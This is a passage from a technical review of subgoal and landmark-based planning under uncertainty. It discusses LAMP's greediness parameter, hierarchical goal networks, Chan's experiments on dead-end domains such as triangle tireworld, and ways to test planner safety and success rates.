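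Mathematical certificates can replace these measurements. In *VeRecycle* (2025), each stage's policy has a certificate that guarantees a minimum success probability, and multiplying these probabilities along the route gives a guaranteed minimum for the whole task. When the system's behavior changes in some region, the method calculates how much of each guarantee still holds, whatever the change within that region. The controller can then choose a new route through the stages least affected.

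### Finding the harmful part by experience

A designer who draws the entry and exit sets by hand may include states from which the next stage can't succeed. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, which shrinks such regions after a learning agent has failed. It works with tasks written as graphs, where each node is a region to reach and each edge is a stage. When a stage falls short of the required success rate, AutoSpec tries four repairs in turn:

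1. It cuts the target region down to the part that successful runs reached, and adds places where runs failed to the area to avoid.
2. It adds an intermediate subgoal, taken from the midpoints of successful runs.
3. It splits the starting region with a flat boundary between the states from which runs succeeded and those from which they failed, and keeps the successful side.
4. It looks for a detour through another region already in the graph.

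The third repair's split comes closest to removing exit states with a low W, because it uses what happened after the agent arrived. It raised the success rate from 40% to 80% in a test where the goal was out of reach from part of the starting region. The first repair raised the success rate from 15% to 85% in another test, where a blocked room inside the target region trapped the agent. On random maps of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the estimated success rate from about 20% to about 60%. Ambadkar and colleagues calculated such rates by multiplying the success rates of the separate stages. The product is reliable only if each stage was tested from the states where the previous stage actually leaves the agent.

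Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the refined task also satisfies the original one. Refinement therefore can't loosen the original requirements, but the remaining exit states may still be unsafe. For instance, the first repair keeps everything inside the smallest convex shape around the states reached, including any trap between two of them. AutoSpec also needs some successes to learn from. With a learning algorithm that spread its training thinly across all stages, several stages never succeeded, so AutoSpec couldn't improve them.

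### Rules that choose safe subgoals for a whole domain

In classical planning, a sketch can guarantee safe subgoals for a whole family of problems. *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* (2020) introduced this notation, a set of rules that each pair a condition with a change. For a domain where an agent delivers packages, one rule is enough: if any packages are undelivered, reduce their number. From any state, the subgoal states are the goal states and any states that result from such a change.

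Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Sketches for Decomposing Planning Problems into Subproblems of Bounded Width*, learn such rules from small problems. Width measures how hard it is to get from one subgoal to the next. If the width is k, the planner can use a breadth-first search that keeps only states that make some combination of at most k facts true for the first time. Under their definition, a sketch has a width only if none of the closest subgoal states is a dead end. If the width is also bounded and the rules can't lead the agent into a cycle, the planner solves every problem in the family in polynomial time without backtracking.

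The definition allows dead ends among the more distant subgoal states. This works for Drexler and colleagues because their planner always goes to a closest subgoal state, and in classical planning it always reaches the chosen state. The learning program marks every dead end in its training problems and accepts a rule that allows a dead end as a subgoal only if a subgoal state that is not a dead end is closer. This protection fails when outcomes are random, because an accident can carry the agent to one of the more distant subgoal states. In a probabilistic problem, the condition has to cover every exit state that the stage policy may reach and exclude unsafe states as well as dead ends.

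The guarantee also depends on the sketch being right for problems the learner has not seen. Aichmüller and Geffner (2024) point out in *Sketch Decompositions for Classical Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the earlier method enforces safety only on its training problems, so someone has to check each domain by hand. Their method trains a neural network to pick the next subgoal from all the states the search can reach. It gives no formal guarantee, but with width 2 it solved all 40 larger test problems in five domains and 38 of 40 in a sixth. With width 1 it solved only 10 of 40 in Logistics, which has no dead ends, so a poor decomposition can cause failure even without them.

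Hofmann and Geffner extend part of this to uncertain outcomes. They combine rules that solve the determinized problems with their learned description of the unsafe states, which they use to forbid risky actions. If the description covers every unsafe state and the rules still solve the determinized problems without the forbidden actions, the combination solves the original problems with probability 1. The rules choose the next state, so each subgoal is one step away. A version with more distant subgoals would have to forbid risky actions at every step along the way.

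## Weighing the current subgoal against the final goal

A planner that can't compute which exit states are safe can still let the final goal influence every action it takes on the way to a subgoal. LAMP, the planner that picks its next landmark while it plans, does this with one number, the greediness parameter θ. At θ = 1 it chooses actions only for the current landmark, and at θ = 0 only for the final goal. (Chan and colleagues write α for this parameter in their 2025 paper.)

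### How LAMP chooses an action

Before it acts, LAMP extracts landmarks and their orderings from the all-outcomes determinization, drops the landmarks that already hold and adds the final goal at the end of the order. It then learns three kinds of values from simulated runs:

- Q_LM(Φ, φ) estimates how well the agent will do on the final goal if it pursues landmark φ next while the set Φ of landmarks remains.
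- Q_φ(s, a) estimates how good action a is in state s for reaching the current landmark φ.
- Q_g(s, a) estimates how good the same action is for reaching the final goal g.

All three are average GUBS scores. A run of cost C earns exp(−C/10), plus a bonus of 1 if it reaches the landmark or goal in question. The planner repeats the following steps:

1. Run a fixed number of rollouts from the current state.
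2. If there is no current landmark, or the current one now holds, remove it from the list. Among the landmarks with no predecessors left, pick the one with the highest Q_LM, and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest θ·Q_φ(s, a) + (1 − θ)·Q_g(s, a), observe the outcome, and return to step 1.

The run ends when the agent reaches the final goal or uses up its budget of actions.

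Each rollout simulates at most 20 actions. It uses the same weighted sum, but with UCB1 scores in place of plain averages, so θ also affects which actions the planner explores. When a rollout reaches the current landmark, the planner picks another and the rollout continues. Afterwards the planner passes four values back along the simulated path: the cost of reaching the landmark, the cost of reaching the final goal, and whether the rollout reached each of them. For every action on the path, it updates Q_g and the Q_φ of the landmark that was current then. It also updates Q_LM, using the score for the final goal. One rollout can therefore improve the values for several landmarks even if it never reaches the goal. The extra work is small, at most one more decision per landmark.

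Some details of LAMP's published pseudocode affect how well it detects danger. A rollout that gets stuck receives the utility of a full-length run without the bonus, which is exp(−2), or about 0.14, at the start of a task. A rollout that runs out of steps receives the same utility, so a dead end scores no worse than a goal 21 steps away. LAMP also updates a landmark's Q_LM only when a rollout achieves that landmark, so rollouts that get stuck on the way don't count against choosing it. LAMP removes a landmark from the list only while that landmark is the current target. If another landmark becomes true in the meantime and then false again, LAMP may try to achieve it again later.

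LAMP does not detect dead ends. Its only protection is that failed rollouts lower Q_g, and if the agent enters a dead end, LAMP fails. Chan lists detecting and avoiding dead ends as future work.

### Where the choice flips

Chan illustrates θ with a problem that has no chance and no dead ends. Action a1 starts a three-step route to the goal that reaches the landmark after two steps. Action a4 reaches the landmark in one step but needs four steps to reach the goal. The values are:

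| Action | Q_φ | Q_g | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 + θ/4 |
| a4 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 + 7θ/8 |

The sums are equal at θ = 1/5. Below that the planner takes the shorter route, and above it the planner takes the detour. In general, suppose one action is better for the goal by Δg and the other is better for the landmark by Δφ. The choice then flips at

θ* = Δg / (Δg + Δφ).

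The same calculation works for the s0 problem, where the short route reaches the landmark in one step but the goal only half the time. With a score of zero for failure, the exact values are:

| Route | Q_φ | Q_g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | exp(−0.1) + 1 ≈ 1.905 | 0.5 × (exp(−0.2) + 1) ≈ 0.909 |
| Long | exp(−0.2) + 1 ≈ 1.819 | exp(−0.3) + 1 ≈ 1.741 |

Here Δg is about 0.831 and Δφ about 0.086, so the risky route scores higher only if θ is above about 0.91. (If a failed run scores 0.14, as in LAMP, the threshold is about 0.90.) The threshold is high because both routes are certain to earn the landmark bonus and differ by only one step in reaching the landmark, while the risky route loses the final-goal bonus half the time.

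Smaller risks are harder to make the planner avoid. Suppose the action at u fails with probability q instead of 0.5. For each value of θ that Chan tested, the table shows the largest q at which the planner still takes the short route.

| θ | Largest risk accepted to save one step |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.3% |
| 0.2 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% |
| 0.8 | 23% |
| 1 | 100% |

The 4.3% at θ = 0 comes from the objective itself, because GUBS with a bonus of 1 trades a little safety for speed. The rest comes from θ. At θ = 0.5, a planner with perfect estimates would accept an 8% risk of failing to save one step. If it faced the same choice ten times, it would complete the task only 43% of the time.

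With exact values, the rule also limits what the planner can give up in a single choice to θ/(1 − θ) × Δφ of the final goal's score, which at θ = 0.2 is a quarter of what it gains on the landmark. A designer who wants fewer failures can raise the bonus instead of lowering θ. With a bonus of 10, the accepted risk at θ = 0.5 falls from 9.0% to 1.5%, because the larger bonus still cancels out between two routes that are both certain to reach the landmark. The exploration constant C must then grow too, or the planner will explore too little for scores of that size.

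These thresholds show that the weighted sum makes up for information missing from Q_φ, which gives every exit state the same bonus. If Q_φ used the exit-state values W instead, both terms would favor the long route, and θ would not affect this choice.

### Why a real search can fail at a lower θ

On triangle tireworld, LAMP reached the goal far less often than plain UCT at every θ above zero that Chan tried, including 0.2, which looks fairly cautious when the values are exact. One reason is the trap at the first landmark on that map. The way LAMP learns suggests other reasons, but the experiments don't separate them, so what follows is inference.

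With few rollouts, the estimates of Q_g are poor. If two rollouts pass through u, there is a one-in-four chance that both succeed, and the short route then looks better than the long one at any θ. Plain UCT makes this mistake too. LAMP and UCT differ most when the goal is so far away that no rollout reaches it. Every action then has the same estimated Q_g, and UCT chooses at random. LAMP has accurate values for the nearby landmark, so any θ above zero makes it take the quickest way there. In the s0 problem, UCT would take the risky route half the time and LAMP every time.

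The goal values also depend on what the rollouts do after the action being evaluated. LAMP's rollouts follow the weighted rule, so Q_g estimates how well the agent will do if it continues to act greedily. Suppose the agent faces three copies of the s0 problem in a row. If the rollouts take the long route in the second and third copies, the planner takes the short route in the first only if θ is above about 0.89. If they take the short route in the later copies, the chance of success is low whatever the agent does first, so Δg shrinks and the threshold falls to about 0.68. With eight copies, the threshold falls to about 0.05.

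More rollouts can correct this. In the last copy the threshold is still close to 0.9, so a planner with a moderate θ learns to take the long route there first. This raises the value of caution in the copy before it, and so on back to the start. But this takes many rollouts, and the agent has to choose its first action using only the rollouts it has already run.

### Subgoals written by hand

LAMP computes its landmarks once, before the agent moves. In a hierarchical goal network, a person supplies the subgoals as methods, which are recipes for splitting a goal into smaller ones. In Chan's example, a method for "block A is on block B" requires first that the tops of both blocks be clear, then that the gripper hold A, and finally that A be on B. The subgoals record what an expert considers a good way to proceed, and they don't have to be landmarks. The planner can choose a method to fit its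 current state.

Chan, Roberts and Nau (2026), in *Probabilistic Hierarchical Goal Network Planning with UCT*, extend this kind of planning to uncertain outcomes. Their planners keep track of a pair made up of the current state and the goals that remain, with their order. Three things can change the pair:

- Release: if a goal with no predecessors holds, the planner removes it from the network. It must do this before anything else.
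- Decomposition: the planner applies a method to a goal with no predecessors, which puts the method's subgoals in front of that goal.
- Action: the agent acts, and the state changes at random.

The agent may take any action that applies, even if no method calls for it. This helps when an accident leaves the agent in a situation the methods don't cover.

Their baseline planner runs UCT on these pairs. Because the pairs form an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, UCT is still guaranteed to find the policy with the highest GUBS score, given unlimited rollouts. Suppose the network for the s0 problem lists the landmark first and the final goal second. The planner stores separate values for "in u with the final goal remaining" and "in v with the final goal remaining", so it eventually learns to take the long route.

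The guarantee covers achieving the whole network in order. If the network starts with only the final goal, the methods can do no lasting harm, because the planner can ignore them and act directly. If a person lists a dangerous subgoal in the starting network, the agent has to achieve it, and the best policy for that network may be worse than the best policy for the final goal alone. Once a method adds a subgoal, the planner can remove it only by achieving it. In the firework problem, a planner that adopts "the match is lit" after the match has burned out can never empty its network, even while the fuse is burning. The baseline can learn to avoid such a method, because these runs count as failures in its rollouts.

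Because the number of pairs grows quickly, a compressed version keeps one entry for each state, with a separate table of values for each subgoal. It reuses those values in every network that contains the subgoal, and chooses the action or method with the highest sum of values over the immediate subgoals (those with no predecessors). Chan acknowledges that this version can settle on a worse policy even with unlimited rollouts.

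In the s0 problem with the same network, the landmark is the only immediate subgoal at the start. The compressed planner compares 1.905 with 1.819 and takes the short route, as LAMP would at θ = 1. More rollouts only make it more likely to make this choice.

Adding up the values causes another problem, because the agent needs all the subgoals but the sum gives credit even when only some are achieved. Suppose three subgoals are open. One action achieves two of them in a single step but makes the third impossible, and scores 2 × 1.905 = 3.81. A second action leads to all three after 14 steps and scores 3 × 1.247 = 3.74. The compressed planner takes the first action because its score is higher, and can then never achieve all three subgoals.

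Chan compared the two versions on 60 problems from four domains. Each planner had 1,000 rollouts per decision, up to 100 actions per run and 32 GB of memory, and the results are averages over 20 runs. The baseline found lower-cost solutions on small problems, such as the first five in the Transport domain. The compressed version did better on larger problems, and only it finished some of them, because the baseline ran out of memory.

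These results show that compression is worthwhile when computation is limited, but they are weak evidence about safety. Every run that hit the action limit counts as 100 in the average cost, whether it was permanently stuck or only slow. The experiments also don't include UCT without methods, so they don't measure how much the methods help.

### One rule for both planners

Chan shows that LAMP and the compressed planner choose actions by the same rule with different weights. If Q_i(s, a) is the value of action a for goal i in the network, both take the action that maximizes

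Σ w(i) × Q_i(s, a).

| Planner | Weights | Changes to the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAMP | θ for the current landmark, 1 − θ for the final goal, 0 for the rest | Landmarks only drop out |
| Compressed planner | 1 for every immediate subgoal, 0 for the rest | Methods can add subgoals |

The rule makes it easy to design planners between these two. For example, a planner that uses handwritten methods could also give some weight to the final goal, which would let it distinguish u from v before choosing a route. Chan suggests looking for less shortsighted weights and combining computed landmarks with handwritten methods.

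Chan's general algorithm updates values only for goals with a positive weight. A planner that gives the final goal a weight of zero therefore has no learned estimates for that goal if the weights change later. LAMP's own rollouts avoid this problem because they update Q_g regardless of θ.

Fixed weights cannot remove the risk completely. If a subgoal has a positive weight, a large gain on it will outweigh a small loss on the final goal in some problems. How often this happens, and therefore which weights are best, depends on the problem.

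### Landmarks as a distance estimate

LAMA, the classical planner that Richter and Westphal describe, always searches for the original goal rather than for individual landmarks, but it uses landmarks to estimate how far away the goal is. Its estimate for a state is the number of landmarks still to be achieved. A landmark achieved earlier counts again if it is now false and either is part of the goal or must hold just before another landmark that has not yet been achieved.

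LAMA keeps a list of the states it has found but not yet explored, and the estimate affects only the order in which it explores them. If a promising route turns out to be blocked, the planner takes another state from the list. The landmark loop of Hoffmann and colleagues keeps no such list, and Richter and Westphal note that it can get trapped in dead ends that LAMA avoids. They also found that the loop made their base planner, Fast Downward, perform worse on average on competition problems from 1998 to 2006.

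Richter and Westphal report that the landmark count by itself is not competitive with established estimates, but it helps when combined with one. On the problems from the 2008 competition, adding it to FF's estimate raised LAMA's score from 220 to 229 out of a possible 270, or from 194 to 217 when the estimates accounted for action costs.

This carries over only partly to probabilistic planning, for two reasons. First, the count doesn't distinguish a good exit state from a bad one, since only the final goal is left in both u and v. Second, LAMA can recover from a wrong turn because it finishes planning before any action is executed, whereas LAMP acts after every batch of rollouts, so a wrong turn may be permanent.

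A Monte Carlo planner could use landmarks to make a first guess about which actions to try, then gradually replace that guess with the results for the final goal. Chan suggests something similar for the compressed planner, whose values could guide a slower planner that does converge to the best policy. LAMP, in contrast, gives the landmark the same weight throughout, even after 5,000 rollouts.

### What an adaptive θ would have to do

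The best θ in Chan's experiments varied with the problem and the number of rollouts. Chan proposes a θ that changes as planning progresses, but no such version of LAMP exists yet.

A method for setting θ, the weight on the current subgoal, would have to lower it as the goal values become reliable, and eventually to zero. Any fixed θ above zero can keep the planner on a risky route however many rollouts it runs. Chan leaves open which ways of setting the weights would preserve UCT's convergence.

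The change would have to happen before each action, while the planner is still simulating. Lowering θ gradually over the run would be too late on triangle tireworld, where the first move can already make the goal unsafe to reach. LAMA is a partial model for this approach. It first searches greedily for any plan, then searches again with less and less weight on its distance estimate. Each new search restarts from the initial state, because continuing the old search tends to improve the end of the plan but leave a bad beginning in place. LAMP would face a similar problem if it lowered θ but kept its old averages, which include rollouts from its greedier phase. It might have to discard those averages or give them less weight.

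To decide how far to lower θ, the planner needs a source of information about risk besides the number of rollouts, such as a dead-end test or a list of unsafe states. When no rollout has reached the final goal, the planner has only the landmark to guide it, which is a reason to set θ high. But a high θ is also risky then, because the planner has no evidence that the goal is still reachable after the landmark. More rollouts may not resolve this if the goal lies beyond the depth limit.

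With that information, θ matters much less. If the start state is safe and the planner has deleted every action that may lead to an unsafe state, no choice of θ can make the final goal unreachable. A high θ may still produce detours, like the four-step route in Chan's example, but the planner can tune θ for speed alone.

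## Testing a subgoal planner on problems with dead ends

A real planner works from estimates, so calculations with exact values cannot show how often it fails. Chan measured the failures of LAMP, which weighs the current landmark against the final goal. LAMP becomes plain UCT when θ = 0, so he could compare the same program with and without subgoals.

### How the experiments worked

Chan used 58 problems from six domains, 29 with dead ends and 29 without. On each problem he combined five values of θ (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1) with ten search budgets, from 5 to 5,000 rollouts per decision. He ran every combination 75 times, for 3,750 runs per problem, and stopped each run after 200 actions.

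Chan's result tables have one row for each budget on each problem, or 290 rows for each group of 29 problems. A row counts as a win for LAMP if at least one of the four greedy settings does significantly better than plain UCT. Because making four comparisons raises the chance of a false win, he lowers the usual threshold of p < 0.05 to 0.05/4 = 0.0125. A problem counts as a win if at least one of its ten rows does.

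### Results without dead ends

The first three domains are a version of Blocksworld in which the gripper may drop a block, a building where gates may send a person back to the first floor, and an air-travel problem with limited fuel. LAMP did significantly better in 25 of the 29 problems and 172 of the 290 rows. The table shows the average number of actions on Blocksworld problem p5, with each unfinished run counted as 200.

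| Rollouts | Plain UCT | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 179.3 | 113.7 | 123.1 | 122.1 |
| 100 | 113.4 | 42.1 | 47.5 | 72.0 |
| 1,000 | 27.5 | 18.4 | 19.6 | 22.2 |
| 5,000 | 19.8 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 18.4 |

With 100 rollouts, θ = 0.2 does nearly as well as plain UCT with 500, which averages 37.4 actions. The gain is larger on the elevator problem p5, where θ = 0.2 averages 23.0 actions with 10 rollouts and plain UCT averages 24.8 with 500. In both problems the gap shrinks as the number of rollouts grows, as expected, because plain UCT converges to the best policy.

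Subgoals don't always make a problem manageable. The landmark program found 30 landmarks for the elevator problem p13, but no setting reached the goal in any run. On the air-travel problem p5, plain UCT never reached the goal, and the best greedy setting still averaged about 188 actions.

None of this is evidence about safety, because the agent can always recover in these domains and a bad exit state only delays it.

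### Triangle tireworld

The 15-town map from the earlier sections is Chan's problem p2. Its only safe route goes through town 9 and must have spares wherever a flat would otherwise strand the car. But the first landmark leads a greedy planner to town 3 instead.

Plain UCT reached the goal in 71% of runs with 5 rollouts, 99% with 100, and 100% from 200 on. The greedy settings stayed between 8% and 47% at every budget. More search helped θ = 0.2 somewhat, from 21% with 5 rollouts to 47% with 5,000, but did not help θ = 0.8, which succeeded in 9% to 17% of runs from 20 rollouts on. This is close to 0.5³ = 12.5%, the chance of making three drives in a row without a flat, which suggests that the car usually took a direct road with no way to repair its tires.

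This map is only one of five that Chan tested. The table shows the success rates on all of them with 1,000 rollouts.

| Map | Plain UCT | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.8 | θ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| p2 | 100% | 41% | 33% | 11% | 12% |
| p3 | 61% | 35% | 17% | 15% | 8% |
| p4 | 15% | 8% | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| p5 | 3% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

On p1, a moderately greedy planner can reach a success rate near or at 100% with enough rollouts. With θ = 0.2, the rate is 73% with 100 rollouts and 99% with 200, and with θ = 0.5 it reaches 100% with 1,000. At θ = 0.8 and above, it never exceeds 77%. This fits the explanation that a planner with a moderate θ learns caution backwards from the goal, which takes more rollouts when the goal is farther away.

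Removing the subgoals is not enough to make a planner safe, because plain UCT also fails when the map is large enough. It never did better than 75% on p3, 15% on p4 or 4% on p5. One likely reason is that rollouts stop after 20 actions, so few reach the end of a long route.

### Exploding blocksworld and tireworld

In exploding blocksworld, a block may detonate when the agent puts it down. Dead ends are common, but moderate greediness often helps. These are the success rates on problem p4.

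| Rollouts | Plain UCT | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.8 | θ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0% | 12% | 9% | 15% | 8% |
| 100 | 7% | 29% | 25% | 28% | 7% |
| 500 | 12% | 41% | 41% | 44% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 39% | 47% | 52% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 55% | 48% | 59% | 59% | 8% |

The figures come from Chan's dissertation. The main text of the 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues gives different figures for the same problem, such as 32% instead of 12% for plain UCT with 500 rollouts, but the paper's appendix agrees with the dissertation. In both versions, moderate greediness does better at small budgets, and θ = 1 does much worse at large ones.

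The gains are larger on two harder problems. On p8, plain UCT succeeded in 15% of runs with 5,000 rollouts, while θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8 both succeeded in 77%. On p9, plain UCT failed in every run at every budget, while θ = 0.8 reached 40%. Subgoals plausibly help by giving the agent a direction, which reduces the risk from aimless actions. An agent whose rollouts never reach the goal picks actions more or less at random, and every block it puts down needlessly may explode.

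On the easy problem p1, with 5,000 rollouts, plain UCT succeeded in all 75 runs, but the fully greedy setting (θ = 1) succeeded in only 64%.

Chan's ordinary tireworld problems have a less dangerous layout than the triangle problems, and subgoals help there only when there are few rollouts. On p15, θ = 0.2 beats plain UCT by 71% to 37% with 5 rollouts and 81% to 49% with 10, but with 20 or more no greedy setting differs significantly from plain UCT. The landmark program found only one landmark in nine of the fifteen problems, which left little to divide into subgoals.

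### What the totals hide

Across all the problems with dead ends, Chan counts 11 wins out of 29 and 42 winning rows out of 290. Of those winning rows, 36 come from exploding blocksworld, 6 from tireworld and none from triangle tireworld, so a different mix of domains would have given a very different total.

LAMP also could not beat plain UCT in 118 rows, because UCT already succeeded in all 75 runs of each. These include all ten rows of an exploding blocksworld problem whose start state satisfies the goal. LAMP won about a quarter of the rows where an improvement was possible.

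However, the totals leave out losses. Exploding blocksworld p1 counts as a win because of the row with 5 rollouts, although θ = 1 did significantly worse than plain UCT at at least five of the larger budgets. Any of the four greedy settings can win a row, so a designer would have to know the best θ in advance to match the count. Always using θ = 0.2 would still have won 35 of the 42 rows, but would have lost significantly in at least 15 others, all in triangle tireworld.

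The p-values behind the count also appear to be wrong. On tireworld p10 with 5 rollouts, plain UCT succeeded in 61 of 75 runs and every greedy setting succeeded in all 75. Fisher's exact test, a close relative of the test Chan used, gives p < 0.0001 for this difference. The dissertation reports 0.04, which is about what 61 and 75 successes out of 100 would give. With the correct number of runs, at least six more tireworld problems count as wins, each because of its results with 5 rollouts. The mistake makes LAMP's record look worse than it was but does not affect the success rates.

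### Designing a test

Problems with avoidable dead ends are the most informative tests. If a safe policy exists, every failure in an unlimited run is due to the planner. On an arbitrary problem, a 60% success rate may be far below the best achievable rate or close to it. On tireworld p1, for example, every setting with at least 20 rollouts succeeded in 51% to 77% of runs, but a tester can't tell from those figures alone whether the planner is weak or the map has no safe policy. On small problems, the deletion algorithm can determine whether a safe policy exists, and value iteration gives the highest achievable success rate.

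In *Tireworld*, Younes (2005) calculates the highest possible probability of success for one competition problem, where each drive causes a flat with probability 0.15 and the car can carry one spare. The best strategy collects spares and succeeds with a probability of just over 0.57. By his figures, the shortest route, nine drives long, succeeds with a probability of about 0.23. A planner that reached the goal in 55% of runs would therefore be close to the best possible, although 55% would look mediocre on its own.

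Some failures may result from the planner's objective. GUBS with a small bonus trades a little risk for saved time, so even a perfect planner using it could fall short of the highest possible success rate. The tester should then also calculate how often the best policy under that objective succeeds.

Success rate and number of actions need to be reported separately. Suppose one planner reaches the goal in 10 actions but only 60% of the time, and another always reaches it in 90. If a failed run counts as 200 actions, the first planner averages 86 and looks slightly better. Averaging only the successful runs is even more misleading, because it gives 10 against 90. It also helps to separate runs where the agent got permanently stuck from runs where it was only too slow, since these are different problems. Chan's success rates count both kinds of failure together.

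The rollout budget should vary over a wide range, because the ranking of the settings can reverse. Someone testing θ = 0.2 on triangle tireworld p1 would reject it at 100 rollouts but find nothing wrong with it at 500. On exploding blocksworld p4, θ = 1 ties with plain UCT at 100 rollouts and trails it by 47 percentage points at 5,000. Problem size matters just as much. On triangle tireworld p5, every setting fails almost every time, so someone who tested only on that problem would conclude that subgoals make no difference.

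The essential comparison is with a search for the final goal alone, using the same budget. Only this comparison shows that the subgoals cause most of the failures on triangle tireworld p2 but not on p5. Chan's baseline is simple, since all its values start at zero and it uses no estimate of the distance to the goal. His experiments therefore show that landmarks can help a simple search, but not that LAMP would beat a planner with a good distance estimate or a dead-end test.

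### How much a perfect record proves

Plain UCT's 100% on triangle tireworld p2 means 75 successes in 75 runs. If a planner fails with probability q, it completes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 75 this gives 0.039, so a perfect record still allows a failure rate of about 3.9%. A handy approximation is 3/n.

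| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One failure in 75 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 6.2%. Pooling runs across budgets lowers the bound. Plain UCT succeeded in all 75 runs at each of the five budgets from 200 rollouts up, and those 375 successes limit its average failure rate over those budgets to 0.8%.

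Success rates near 50% are less certain. If the true rate is 50%, the rate measured over 75 runs will often be off by as much as 11 percentage points. On triangle tireworld p3, plain UCT scored 75% with 2,000 rollouts and 60% with 5,000, but most or all of that drop may be due to chance.

These bounds apply only to the tested problem, start state and settings. The planner that never failed on p2 with 1,000 rollouts failed in 39% of runs on p3. No practical number of runs can establish that a policy is safe, because the runs would have to rule out every failure rate above zero.

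### Checking a policy exactly

If the model is known and the policy is fixed, the tester can calculate the success rate instead of estimating it:

1. Begin at the start state and list every state the policy may reach, following all possible outcomes of each action it chooses.
2. Give every goal state the value 1. Give the value 0 to every state from which no sequence of outcomes under this policy leads to a goal.
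3. For each remaining state s, write the equation V(s) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, π(s)) × V(s′), and solve all the equations together.

V(s₀) is the exact probability that the policy reaches the final goal. Computing it takes much less work than finding the best policy, because the policy picks only one action in each state and may never visit most states.

Younes's tireworld shows how the calculation works when no state repeats. Suppose the car has a spare on board and must make four drives to the next town that stocks them, arriving with good tires. Write V(n, 1) for the chance of success with n drives left and a spare on board, and V(n, 0) for the chance without one. Then

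V(n, 1) = 0.85 × V(n − 1, 1) + 0.15 × V(n − 1, 0), and V(n, 0) = 0.85 × V(n − 1, 0),

with both equal to 1 when n = 0.

| Drives left | With a spare | Without a spare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.978 | 0.723 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.614 |
| 4 | 0.890 | 0.522 |

The result, 0.89, matches the figure Younes gets by adding the chances of no flats and exactly one flat. Longer calculations by hand make it easy to miss a case. His 0.23 for the direct route is 0.85⁹, the chance of no flats in all nine drives. If a flat on arrival does no harm, as his rules imply, the exact value is 0.85⁸, or about 0.27. The equations account for such details automatically if they are modeled correctly.

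When the agent can return to an earlier state, the equations refer to each other. Suppose an action reaches the goal with probability 0.6, leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.3, and leads to a dead end with probability 0.1. If the policy keeps trying, V = 0.6 + 0.3V, so V = 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.857. Step 2 matters in such cases because a policy that does nothing forever gives the equation V = V, which any number satisfies. Setting the value to 0 beforehand removes the ambiguity.

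A tester who only wants to know whether the policy is safe doesn't need to solve the equations. A policy in a finite model is safe exactly when every state it may reach has some path to the goal under that policy. This check does not depend on the probabilities, so it finds a one-in-a-million failure as easily as a common one. In the s0 problem, it finds the dead end behind u as soon as it follows the short route.

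For a subgoal planner, the state must also include anything else the choice of action depends on, such as the current subgoal, the landmarks already achieved and, under a time limit, the number of actions left. LAMP is harder to check because it runs new rollouts before every action and may choose differently the next time it visits the same state. A tester could freeze its values after a long search and check the resulting policy, but the result would hold only for the frozen version.

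On a problem small enough to compute P* for every state, a tester can also judge each of LAMP's actions by how much it lowers P* on average, the same measure of loss used for whole stages. A single run is then enough to reveal a mistake such as taking the short route in the s0 problem, even if the agent gets lucky at u and reaches the goal. If the time limit ends a run, the tester should count any remaining P* as lost too. Recording these losses in triangle tireworld would show how much of its chance of reaching the goal the car loses on the first drive to town 3 and how much it loses later.

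## Backtracking, replanning and falling back on the final goal

Even a well-tested subgoal planner will sometimes make a mistake, and its options then depend on whether the agent has already acted. During a search the agent has not moved yet, so the planner can return to any stored state and try something else. Once the agent has acted, it can go back only if some action undoes what it did. For example, if the planner finds in simulation that the car would get stuck in A with a flat tire, it has wasted only some computing time, but a driver who discovers this in A can't complete the trip.

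### When the next subgoal is out of reach

Hoffmann and colleagues consider two ways for their landmark loop to recover when the base planner finds no plan for any of the current leaves. The first restarts from the initial state and gives the base planner the original goal. The second, which they call the safety net, also gives it the original goal but starts from s, the state in which the failed round began.

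If the base planner is complete, starting again makes the loop complete too, and the landmarks become an optional first attempt. However, the planner discards everything the loop achieved. The safety net keeps that progress, but it restores completeness only if the problem has no dead ends, because no planner can reach the goal if s is a dead end. Without dead ends, the goal is still reachable from s, and the base planner finds the rest of the way.

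In the firework example, falling back on the final goal is enough. The match has burned out and the planner can no longer achieve "the match is lit", so it drops that subgoal and plans for the firework, which only requires waiting for the fuse. Falling back doesn't help the driver with a flat tire in A.

Hoffmann and colleagues left the safety net out of their experiments because the loop rarely failed, and when it did, it mostly failed early and in dead ends, where the safety net could help little or not at all. They consider its practical value unclear even in problems without dead ends.

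Trying the loop first, then starting again with the base planner if it fails, may save time even when the loop often fails. If the loop takes time t and succeeds with probability p, and the base planner alone takes time T, this approach takes t + (1 − p)T on average, which is less than T whenever p is greater than t/T. In Freecell, the averages were 3 seconds in the loop and 54 for the base planner alone. If failed attempts ended as quickly as successful ones, trying the loop first would save time on average if it succeeded more than once in 18 attempts.

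When outcomes are random, a planner that falls back on the final goal in state x succeeds with probability at most P*(x), which is 0.5 in state u. If no outcome can lead to a dead end, P* is 1 everywhere, and falling back on the final goal works as well as it does in classical planning, provided the base planner finds policies that are certain to succeed.

The planner can also fall back on the final goal too late. It does so only when it finds no way to the next subgoal, but in many unsafe states a way still exists. A car in A with good tires can drive on to B, so the planner won't fall back until a tire is flat.

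### Adding single actions to the subgoals

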